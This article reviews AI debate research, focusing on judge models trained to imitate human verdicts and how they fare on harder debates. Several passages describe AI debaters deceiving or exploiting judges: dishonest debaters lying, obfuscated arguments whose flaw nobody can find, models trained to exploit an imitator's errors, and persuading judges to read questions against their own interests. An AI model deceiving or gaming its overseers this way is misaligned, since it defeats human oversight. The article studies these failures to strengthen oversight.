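# How judges trained on human verdicts generalize to harder AI debates

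## AI debate and judges trained to imitate people

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way by rewarding the debater that convinces the judge, in the hope that honesty turns out to be the winning strategy over many debates. Training takes far more debates than people have time to judge. One solution is to train another model, an imitator, to predict people's verdicts on some debates, and then have it judge the rest. But people give reliable verdicts only on debates they can follow, and the method is meant for questions where following the debate is difficult. The method's value therefore depends on how an imitator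 behaves on debates harder than the ones it learned from.

### A debate about an unread story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate in place of skilled AI debaters, which did not yet exist. One debate was about "The Cool War", a science fiction story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, has orders to switch places with an American colonel. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A had to argue that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and debater B had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could read only their arguments and the short verbatim quotations they chose to reveal.

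The judge started at even odds. A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents, under arrest over a cache of small arms, complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. B quoted Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, wrongly saying that A's evidence never mentioned arms. A protested, and also showed that Pashkov describes himself in the story as short and fat. The judge apologized, moved to 60% for A, and asked how buying weapons could have led to an arrest. A then quoted the decisive line, in which Pashkov drops an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, onto the front seat of a stolen car. The judge had asked B for the full text of the sale, and B used up the quotation allowance on it, including the sentence where Pashkov pockets that invoice. The judge finished at 99% for A, the correct side, saying that A's evidence all came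 later in the story and that B had contested none of it.

B's best quotation was genuine but supported the wrong answer. The judge avoided that answer because B's opponent knew the rest of the plot. Michael and colleagues also gave the question to a different judge under a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one, and nobody argues back. Here the consultant had to defend B. The session had eleven speeches, compared with three from each side in the debate. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant conceded that the Cubans had been caught with arms and called it a tough case to make. The consultant never mentioned the car. The judge voted 60% for B but correctly suspected that some evidence was still hidden.

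The researchers picked these transcripts to show the contrast, so they illustrate how debate can help but not how often it does. In the full collection, judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human expert. Two copies of GPT-4 also debated the Pashkov question. The judge again reached the right answer, but with only 65% confidence, and complained that the argument had become circular.

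Several later experiments use this hidden-passage setup, in which the debaters have read a story and the judge sees only what they quote. Nobody could yet test debate with systems that think better than people do, so the experiments use debaters who know more than the judge, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. The stories in the 2023 study averaged 27,700 characters, and each debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally put on the correct one, minus 0.05 for every time they chose to continue. A final probability of 99% on the correct answer loses the judge almost nothing, 50% loses 1 point, and 1% loses more than 6. Judges do best on average by reporting what they believe, which is useful if someone later wants to train a model on the reports.

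### The 2018 proposal

In the original rules, both debaters see the question and each states an answer of their own choice, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and a model can train by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, people can use the model's opening answer without running the debate, since the model has learned to open with answers it could defend.

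Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater needs to find only one flaw in a liar's argument, all of which the liar has to defend. Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A human who stopped listening after any of the early statements might have chosen wrongly. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the human's mind. Considerations about beaches, seasons and prices form an enormous tree of arguments, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative because each debater had a strong incentive to steer it toward the other's weakest point.

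The argument can be made exact for counting primes. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below about a billion. Bob asks her to split the total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that count in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they are disagreeing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can therefore catch the lie by doing some addition and checking whether that one number is prime.

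Let H(q, x) be a judge's check of a proposed solution x to a question q. A single model trained to satisfy the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x that H accepts", which make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent can answer with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts", and further turns continue to alternate "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debaters can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

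Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It is inexact because H never errs on the small step at the end, while people do. People are also prone to belief bias, which means they tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The theory implies that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but nobody knows whether people reach it. Any model that replaces people as judges must reach it too.

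### Why a model takes over the judging

The 2023 study had 19 participants and collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August. That is a good number for a study with human subjects but very few for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a great many attempts and adjusts according to their scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used eight verdicts per attempt, all from a fixed AI judge. At that rate, 413 human verdicts would cover about fifty attempts.

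In a short passage, Irving and colleagues propose saving human time by training models to predict the human's decision and letting them judge most debates. They argue that judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor need not be as capable as the debaters and should need less training data. They add that researchers can measure how well the predictor matches a person by showing both of them the same debate. This test can measure agreement, but a perfect imitator would pass it even while repeating the person's mistakes.

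OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web announcement that accompanied the paper, likewise says judges would be humans "or models trained from sparse human judgements". It also notes that debate does not attempt to deal with distributional shift, the trouble a model has with inputs unlike its training data. A model trained to imitate human verdicts on easy debates faces a clear case of this when it judges hard ones.

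In the paper's one experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier as the judge. It learned to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, so the weak judge did much better when debaters chose its evidence. Its errors with random pixels were spread fairly widely, but the successful lies in debates clustered on 8s and 9s. The paper suggests these were easy to fake probably because players could not reveal blank pixels. The judge learned from correct labels rather than by imitating people, but the experiment still shows, on a small scale, how debaters who select the evidence find the weak spots of a judge trained on evidence nobody selected.

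Training on predicted human judgment predates debate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard loop. A model produces behavior, people choose between pairs of samples, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then trains to maximize the predicted reward, while new comparisons update the reward model. Language model developers use the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make assistants helpful. An imitator is a reward model whose input is a whole argument between opponents instead of a single answer, so research on reward models bears on debate. A known weakness of the method is that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers that merely sound true. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version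 of this problem, in which a non-expert hears from one expert who is deliberately misleading half the time.

### The 2023 training plan

Michael and colleagues end their paper with a plan to replace their human debaters and judges with models. The first step is to collect hard questions in many subjects, each with a known true answer and a plausible false one, where the complete case for the truth would be too long to fit in a debate. Skilled people who are not experts in the subject then judge debates between AI systems, between experts, or both. They receive continuous feedback on their results and training in calibration, which means matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. An AI judge learns from this data, and AI debaters train against it by self-play. Throughout, people add verdicts on new subjects and on the improving debaters' debates, so that the judge does not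 become outdated and the debaters do not learn to exploit its errors.

The plan by Michael and colleagues leaves open whether the judge should learn to predict the correct answers, the probabilities that human judges gave, or a mixture. Training on correct answers requires an answer key, so an imitator has the advantage that it can learn from verdicts on any question people are willing to judge, including questions whose answer nobody knows. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, later built a judge from human verdicts and trained debaters against it.

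The paper's open problems include whether the AI judge generalizes to new domains and very hard questions. Most of the work proposed there concerns people: experiments to verify that human judgments stay accurate and calibrated in these settings, and that humans can successfully judge very hard questions. A judge trained to imitate people can fail on a hard debate either by departing from the verdict people would reach or by reproducing their mistake. Only an answer key can reveal the second kind of failure, and the questions of real interest don't have one.

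They also raise the problem that a judge built on a large language model may have already learned the answers. The stories in their dataset are in the public domain, and a model whose original training included "The Cool War" could predict the right verdict while ignoring the debate. Such a judge would look excellent only on questions whose answers it had already learned. They think training on human verdicts instead of correct answers might help, but they are not sure it would solve the problem.

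### What makes a debate harder

"Harder" can mean several things, and a judge might cope with one of them and fail at another.

A debate may require more expertise from the judge. In the hidden-passage setup, the judge lacks only the text, and an hour's reading would close the gap. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a single inference, but that inference may still involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such gaps in expertise, or to gaps in reasoning skill.

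Harder debates may have to include longer arguments. Human debaters in the 2023 study typically settled a question by revealing 3.5% of the story, but some knowledge may not be possible to convey so briefly. An expert's intuition, for example, is built up from thousands of cases, so a debater can't point to a single piece of evidence for it. Even if both sides argue as well as possible, the judge could be left with two arguments too complicated to compare.

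A judge trained to imitate people can generalize poorly to a new subject even when the arguments are short and simple. The human judges in the 2023 study knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%. Their verdicts therefore include almost no examples of people who start with a firm opinion, as most people would on a political or ethical question. A model trained on those verdicts would have to extrapolate how such people weigh arguments.

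More capable debaters can also make the same question harder to judge by arguing it better. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) separates the effect of stronger answers from that of new questions, using judges trained to grade mathematical answers. It tests whether a judge can assess new answers to questions it saw in training, and reports that judges trained on older models' answers struggle with those of newer, stronger models. But those judges graded answers with no opponent present. In a debate the honest side gets stronger too, and if lying is harder than refuting a lie, better debaters should make the judge's work easier.

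Finally, researchers can define a debate as hard if people often judge it wrongly. This measure is the most convenient but explains the least, since any of the causes above could lower accuracy. It also requires an answer key, and it depends heavily on which people judge and how much time they have. The 2023 questions come from QuALITY-HARD, a set of questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. These questions are hard for someone in a hurry, but they still count as easy for training an imitator, because careful readers agree on the answer and anyone can check it.

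### Research tool or real judge

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024) reported that in the safety team's early experiments, debate between models had done worse than theory led them to expect, and stronger debaters had improved judge accuracy only to a limited extent. The team's impression was that the arguments were quite good but the AI judges were bad at weighing them. They were therefore training AI judges to be "better proxies of human judges", and planned to train the debaters afterwards.

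A reader asked in the comments what would happen once no human judge was accurate enough to learn from. The team replied that they were training judges mainly to run experiments faster than they could with people, and that they pictured using human judges to align a model in practice. They could imagine using AI judges for that too, but would first want to see "significantly more validation".

Judges used for research and judges used to train deployed models have to meet different standards. A research judge has to resemble people closely enough that a comparison between training methods comes out the same way, and the researcher can check whether it did by looking up the correct answers afterwards. When a judge trains a deployed model, there is no such check, and the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that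 most of the team's effort on supervising stronger systems was going into debate experiments, none of them published at that point. The study by Kenton and colleagues, including Shah, followed in August. Its judge was an off-the-shelf model that the team had not trained on human verdicts.

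## Quick verdicts, careful verdicts and the truth

Anyone who trains a judge model on past debates has to choose what it should predict for each one. The target could be the recorded verdict, which is the probability a person actually gave. It could be the careful verdict, which the same person would give with ample time, training and help weighing the arguments. Or it could be the correct answer from an answer key, even if no judge would have reached it. These mostly coincide on easy debates, so the choice hardly matters there, but on hard debates a model can predict one of them well and the others badly.

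### One debate, several possible labels

One of the debates that Michael and colleagues published is about "Stalemate in Space", a story in which a woman, Evelyn, dances for Perat, an official who can probe minds. The question was what their relationship is like. Debater A had to argue that Perat manipulated Evelyn because he had probed her true consciousness. Debater B had to argue for the correct answer, that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him.

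The judge started at even odds. A quoted a line in which Perat keeps his probe in Evelyn's mind while she dances, and B quoted one in which he accepts her "at her own face value, as supplied by her false memories". The judge went to 65% for A. A then claimed that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her own father. B answered that another woman had fired, and quoted a passage about how Evelyn could elude the probe without much difficulty. The judge moved to 75% for B. After that, the debaters argued mostly about who had fired the shot. The judge swung back to 67% for A, decided that B had no evidence of another woman at the scene, and finished at 99% for A. According to Michael and colleagues, B had chosen to lie about the story and lost because A exposed the lie.

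The recorded verdict is therefore 99% for A, and the correct answer is B. Nobody collected a careful verdict, but we can guess at one. A judge with more time might notice that knowing who the killer is doesn't settle whether Perat trusted Evelyn, and that A never addressed the quotation about eluding the probe. That judge might give B 70%. Another careful judge might reason that people seldom lie when the truth is on their side, and give A 60%. Both verdicts are defensible and far from 99% for A. An imitator trained on the recorded verdicts would probably learn the cruder rule of turning strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, because the 2023 judges usually did so. That rule is sensible in general but gives the wrong answer here.

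More care would have prevented only some of the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues tagged each human debate that ended in a wrong verdict with one or more causes. In 38% of these debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. A more patient judge would probably avoid many of these errors. But in 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, which the judge couldn't have found by studying the transcript more carefully.

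The answer key can be wrong too. A debate about a story called "Rx" asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Debater A said that neither was right, quoted a line that gives the specialties as medicine and surgery, and then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The confused judge put 60% on "Unknown", which was the keyed answer. Debaters who had read the stories rated about 10% of the keyed answers as fully arguable and another 3% as more wrong than right. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. They had told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so the recorded verdicts are guesses about the question writer's label.

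### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a model trained to imitate careful people gives the same verdict as they do on 90 out of 100 debates, and the people are right on 75. The model's accuracy depends on which ten debates they disagree on. If the people were right on all ten, the model is right on only 65. If the people were wrong on all ten, the model is right on 85, and models do sometimes become more accurate than the people they imitate. If the disagreements are random, an average of 7.5 will fall on debates the people got right and 2.5 on debates they got wrong, so the model will be right on 70 on average.

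The general rule is that the imitator's error rate lies within its rate of disagreement with careful people of those people's own error rate. Let p be the people's error rate, m the imitator's, and d the share of debates on which they disagree. When there are only two answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement. Write x for the share of debates where only the people are right, and y for the share where only the imitator is. Then d = x + y, while m − p = x − y. Since x and y can't be negative, their difference is never larger than their sum, so

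|m − p| ≤ d.

Here p is 25% and d is 10%, so m must be between 15% and 35%. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) likewise states that any two classifiers with error rates a and b can disagree on anywhere from |a − b| to a + b of the cases. Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time could therefore agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of debates.

Real judges fall between these extremes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges with no special instructions were right in about 70% of debates on disputed factual claims, comparable to people. Their similar accuracy did not make them interchangeable, because models and people agreed on only 66% to 68% of debates. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and agree 68% of the time, then only the person is right in about 16 debates out of 100, and only the model is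 right in another 16.

The rule also shows the drawback of training on quick verdicts instead of careful ones. If quick verdicts match careful ones on 85% of debates, and an imitator matches the quick ones on 95%, then it matches the careful ones on between 80% and 90%. If careful people are right 75% of the time, the imitator's accuracy could be anything from 55% to 95%, which is too wide a range to rely on. The calculation also requires all these rates to describe the same set of debates. The rates ignore confidence, so a judge that gives the right answer a 51% probability counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

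### Predicting what people conclude when they take their time

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to train models on something close to careful verdicts. Their subjects judged single statements, with no debaters, but good labels took a long time to produce, as they do when training a model to imitate a debate judge. A single label could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organization that ran the study with Oxford researchers. The team planned to collect many fast answers and few slow ones. If a question is very easy or hopelessly hard for someone, extra time changes little, so a model that could recognize such questions could use the fast answer in place of the slow one.

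They gathered more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people estimated, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the second, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could use a search engine. The correct answers there came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each person gave a probability that the statement was true and could revise it twice. On estimation questions they had 15 seconds for the fast answer, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one. For political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even a slow answer took at most eight minutes.

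The models had to predict the slow probability that a particular person gave to a particular question. Their loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the test set. If someone said 80% and the model predicted 50%, the loss was 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The researchers also hid many slow answers from the training data to imitate a scarcity of them. The light version kept the slow answers for 10% of person-question pairs, and the heavy version kept only 3%.

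The table gives the mean squared error of each method, so lower is better.

| Method | Political, all slow answers | Political, 10% kept | Political, 3% kept | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 10% kept | Estimation, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
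| Linear neural network | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Pooled regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| True answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Average response to true or false items | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

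The first four methods resemble film recommendation systems, predicting a person's answer from patterns in everyone's answers. The cruder pooled regression combines all the answers to a question, ignoring who gave them and what the question was about. It still did best or nearly best throughout, which the researchers took as a sign that their models had learned little about people or questions. The neural networks did barely better than always answering 50%, and the linear one sometimes did worse on estimation questions.

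The most useful result comes from two methods that had access to the answer key. One predicted that everyone would give the true answer with full confidence. Its error on political statements was 0.242, far worse than the 0.137 for always saying 50%. People lean towards the truth but hedge, so knowing the true answer isn't enough to predict theirs. If someone puts 65% on a true statement, a prediction of 100% has an error of about 0.12, while a prediction of 50% has an error of about 0.02. The gap between the two errors in the table implies that people put an average of 64.5% on the correct side of a political statement.

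The other method used the key only to look up how people respond on average to true items and to false ones, and predicted that average. Its error on political statements was 0.112, lower than that of every method without the key. An imitator can therefore do well by working out the right answer and then lowering its confidence to a human level. Evans and colleagues similarly suggested that a strong reasoning model that could predict the truth would improve the predictions. But on estimation questions, the pooled regression with all the slow answers available had an error of 0.098, lower than the key-based average's 0.111. Other people's answers presumably show how hard a question is or whether it tends to mislead, which is information the key doesn't contain.

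The choice of score matters here too, because agreement with human judges and error on their probabilities measure different skills. Evans and colleagues note that slow answers to true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore match most people's verdicts if a researcher counted only which side they favored, even though it did so badly on squared error.

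The researchers acknowledged serious problems with their dataset. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, so the data offered only a weak test of whether a model can predict the effect of deliberation. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, their models could not learn much from the wording of the questions. The test set was also a random sample of the whole dataset, so the same questions and people could appear in training. A model could therefore predict one person's slow answer from other people's answers to the same question, which is impossible for a question nobody has judged. The study did not test how well models predict answers to new questions or harder ones.

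Modern language models have probably removed the difficulty with wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday reasoning and found that they tend to make the same errors. In 15 of 22 combinations of question category and prompt format, one fairly small model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as closely as those people's answers correlated with each other. This suggests that models could be useful for predicting recorded verdicts but, at least on questions like these, less useful for correcting them.

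### The case for each target

Recorded verdicts are the easiest labels to collect, but they cause problems when another model is trained against the predictions of a model that imitates them. Evans's 2017 slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, warn that optimizing for easily collected signals may work at first, because they correlate with careful judgment, but that the two eventually diverge. The 2018 report gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. The student can quickly reject a lecture with inaudible sound, but may need to do some research to find out that a lecture that seemed useful is full of mistakes. A recommender trained on first impressions would keep suggesting lectures of the second kind.

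Careful verdicts are a natural remedy, provided that care improves them. In the pilot study Evans presented, accuracy on estimation questions rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest, and on political statements from 56% to 65%. Debate can also help people reconsider. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. But in Evans's pilot, the squared error on political statements tended to rise with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. More time alone is therefore a poor way to get careful verdicts, and training in calibration might matter more.

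*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. People's direct answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic thinking, and people also lack knowledge and time. One could therefore define the right target as the answer a person would give without these limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. According to the paper, however, this idea may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a mixture of processes, with reasoning as only one part. No one can collect such a verdict, so any label in a dataset is at best an approximation made in limited time.

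When a reliable answer key exists and the goal is a judge that picks the right answer, there seems little reason to prefer a fallible person's opinion on the same question. But many answer keys are themselves human verdicts. Evans and colleagues point out that the "truth" in their political task was just an especially slow judgment by professional fact-checkers.

Some questions cannot have an answer key. Evans gave this as a reason for predicting slow judgments, since many of the judgments of interest depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. He and his colleagues began a third task, in which researchers rated how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. The error bound doesn't apply to questions like that, because there is no error rate to put into it. Researchers can only measure agreement with people who have thought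 about the question.

Those people may not agree with each other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects disputes about what is good or bad to persist between individuals and cultures even after ideal reflection. It proposes that an AI system should recognize such a dispute and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or return the question to humans for further deliberation. An imitator could support this only if it predicted the distribution of careful verdicts, because the average probability can be the same whether people are confident but disagree or are all unsure.

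The answer to even a factual question may depend on who asks it. Michael and colleagues observe that real use has no question writer whose intention could settle an ambiguity, so the debaters would have to learn about the judge's situation, values and reasons for asking. They worry that debaters could exploit this by persuading the judge to interpret the question in a way that goes against the judge's own interests. A model that judges on someone's behalf would have to know enough about that person to notice when this happens.

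## How people and AI models judge hard debates

A judge model that perfectly imitated people would repeat their mistakes, so its value depends on how well people judge hard debates. Researchers have mostly measured this on questions with known answers. Their studies have found anything from a clear benefit from debate to none, partly because they gave judges different information and compared debate with different alternatives.

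### Accuracy and confidence when the story is hidden

Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy across 154 debates between people and 74% across 96 consultancies with a human expert. If the two formats were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely between judges. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck probably explains some of this variation, but if the differences are real, choosing whose verdicts to imitate could matter as much as choosing debate over consultancy.

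Debate beat consultancy only when the experts were skilled. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less persuasive when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of its dishonest consultancies, but in only 74% of its honest ones. Overall, they were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 80% of consultancies with it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 also wasted much of its quotation allowance in debates, where 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Michael and colleagues infer that as experts get better, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less so. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of one 2023 model with one group of people.

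Calibration was measured by grouping final verdicts into ten-point bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges in human debates were underconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition, and in human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

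This overconfidence lowers a judge's score under the study's scoring rule. A judge who always says 99% and is right 88% of the time loses an average of 0.81 points per debate, not counting the penalty for extra rounds, but would lose only 0.53 by saying 88%. An imitator trained on the stated probabilities would also learn the overconfidence, and a debater trained against that imitator would receive almost the full reward for each win, even though about one win in eight would be wrong.

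Judges made mistakes for many reasons besides missing an argument or stopping too soon. In 29% of the wrongly judged debates, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 17% the judge misread the question, and in 13% the judge relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior. Only about 24 debates were judged wrongly, so 29% is seven debates and 13% is three. In consultancies, the most common cause of error, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest expert.

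A third of the wrong debate verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round in both cases, which would be an easy way to get better human verdicts for training AI judges.

### Short debates with the story in view

Earlier experiments with the same kind of question had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers prepared one argument of up to 500 characters for each of two answers, with up to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to pick an answer. Each worker rotated through three versions of the task, seeing the story alone, with the quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. They were most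 accurate with the quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. A quarter of those surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments.

The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so rebuttals might have helped. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument against each side in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. When judges saw the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not significant.

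The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did better by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without the arguments, and abstentions rose to about one in five or more. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the null result, because annotators rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for correct answers higher.

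Michael and colleagues point to several differences in their design. Their judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate. The judges could also question the debaters and ask for another round, so a debater could never be sure that a lie in the last speech would go unchallenged. These changes are all reasonable, but the researchers made them together, so nobody can tell which mattered.

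The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone, while Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy and had no condition in which judges saw only the debaters' quotations. The quotations may therefore have helped their judges much more than the arguments did. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters, so the amount of evidence can't explain the result by itself, but a dishonest consultant leaves out the quotations that matter. If judges benefit mainly from the quotations, an imitator could do well in this setup by learning to match quotations to answers, a skill of little use in a dispute about a proof.

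### Flaws that neither debater can find

A decisive quotation could settle many of the story debates. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes what can go wrong without such evidence. They had people debate tricky physics questions. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the judges were online workers who knew less physics than the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which neither debater could find the mistake, though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can only give the weak reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

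In a simple example of a false argument that is hard to refute, two debaters dispute whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows whether a number has smaller factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but working out which would take real progress towards factoring the number.

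In this case, a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than running the test and so distrust the second argument. Barnes and Christiano found no similar clue in the physics debates. The dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument will hold up, but so will almost every step in an obfuscated one.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A judge who instead estimates the probability that each step is right would have to tell 99.9% from 100% at every step, because if each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37%. The judges in the 2023 study could not even tell 88% from 95%. In the physics debates, the honest side often needed a judge to be at least 99% confident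 about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

These arguments are not especially hard to build. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that would have about even odds of being true if their answer were wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim the same way, with further claims. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, and an opponent with the same knowledge may not know either.

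On an easy question, the judge can check the whole argument, so an obfuscated one is unlikely to succeed. On a hard question, the honest argument may also have to be long, because an expert has to replace intuition with many small steps that a layperson can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computation, saying that a short argument an AI judge could follow may become impossibly long when broken into steps simple enough for a person.

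The prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal avoids this problem because Bob can always say which half of the range has the wrong count. If Bob knew that the total was wrong but couldn't count the primes in either half, he would be stuck. This can't happen in the PSPACE result, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with the computing power they have.

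Barnes said on AXRP that it should be fairly easy to train a model to imitate people judging small parts of a transcript. That is one reason to use imitators, but it is weakened because a judge that is right about nearly every part can still accept an argument with one fatal flaw. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone able to check enough steps could skip the debate, have both debaters write out their whole argument and run an imitator over every line. Even then, an imitator that wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps would reject about ten steps of a sound 1,000-step argument.

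Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debates were short and grounded in a text. For harder questions, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes new rules meant to prevent such arguments. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists testing these rules with human participants as an open task. It also calls for experiments on whether small changes to a debate can produce drastically different results. If they can, even an imitator that is usually right could be unreliable on debates very similar to those it has seen.

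### People who start out wrong

Nearly all the judges in the 2023 study began with no opinion about the answer. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 decisions by people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. The ten topics were scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

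Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The contrast looks larger than it is because the debate group started with lower accuracy, and the two groups finished only about nine points apart.

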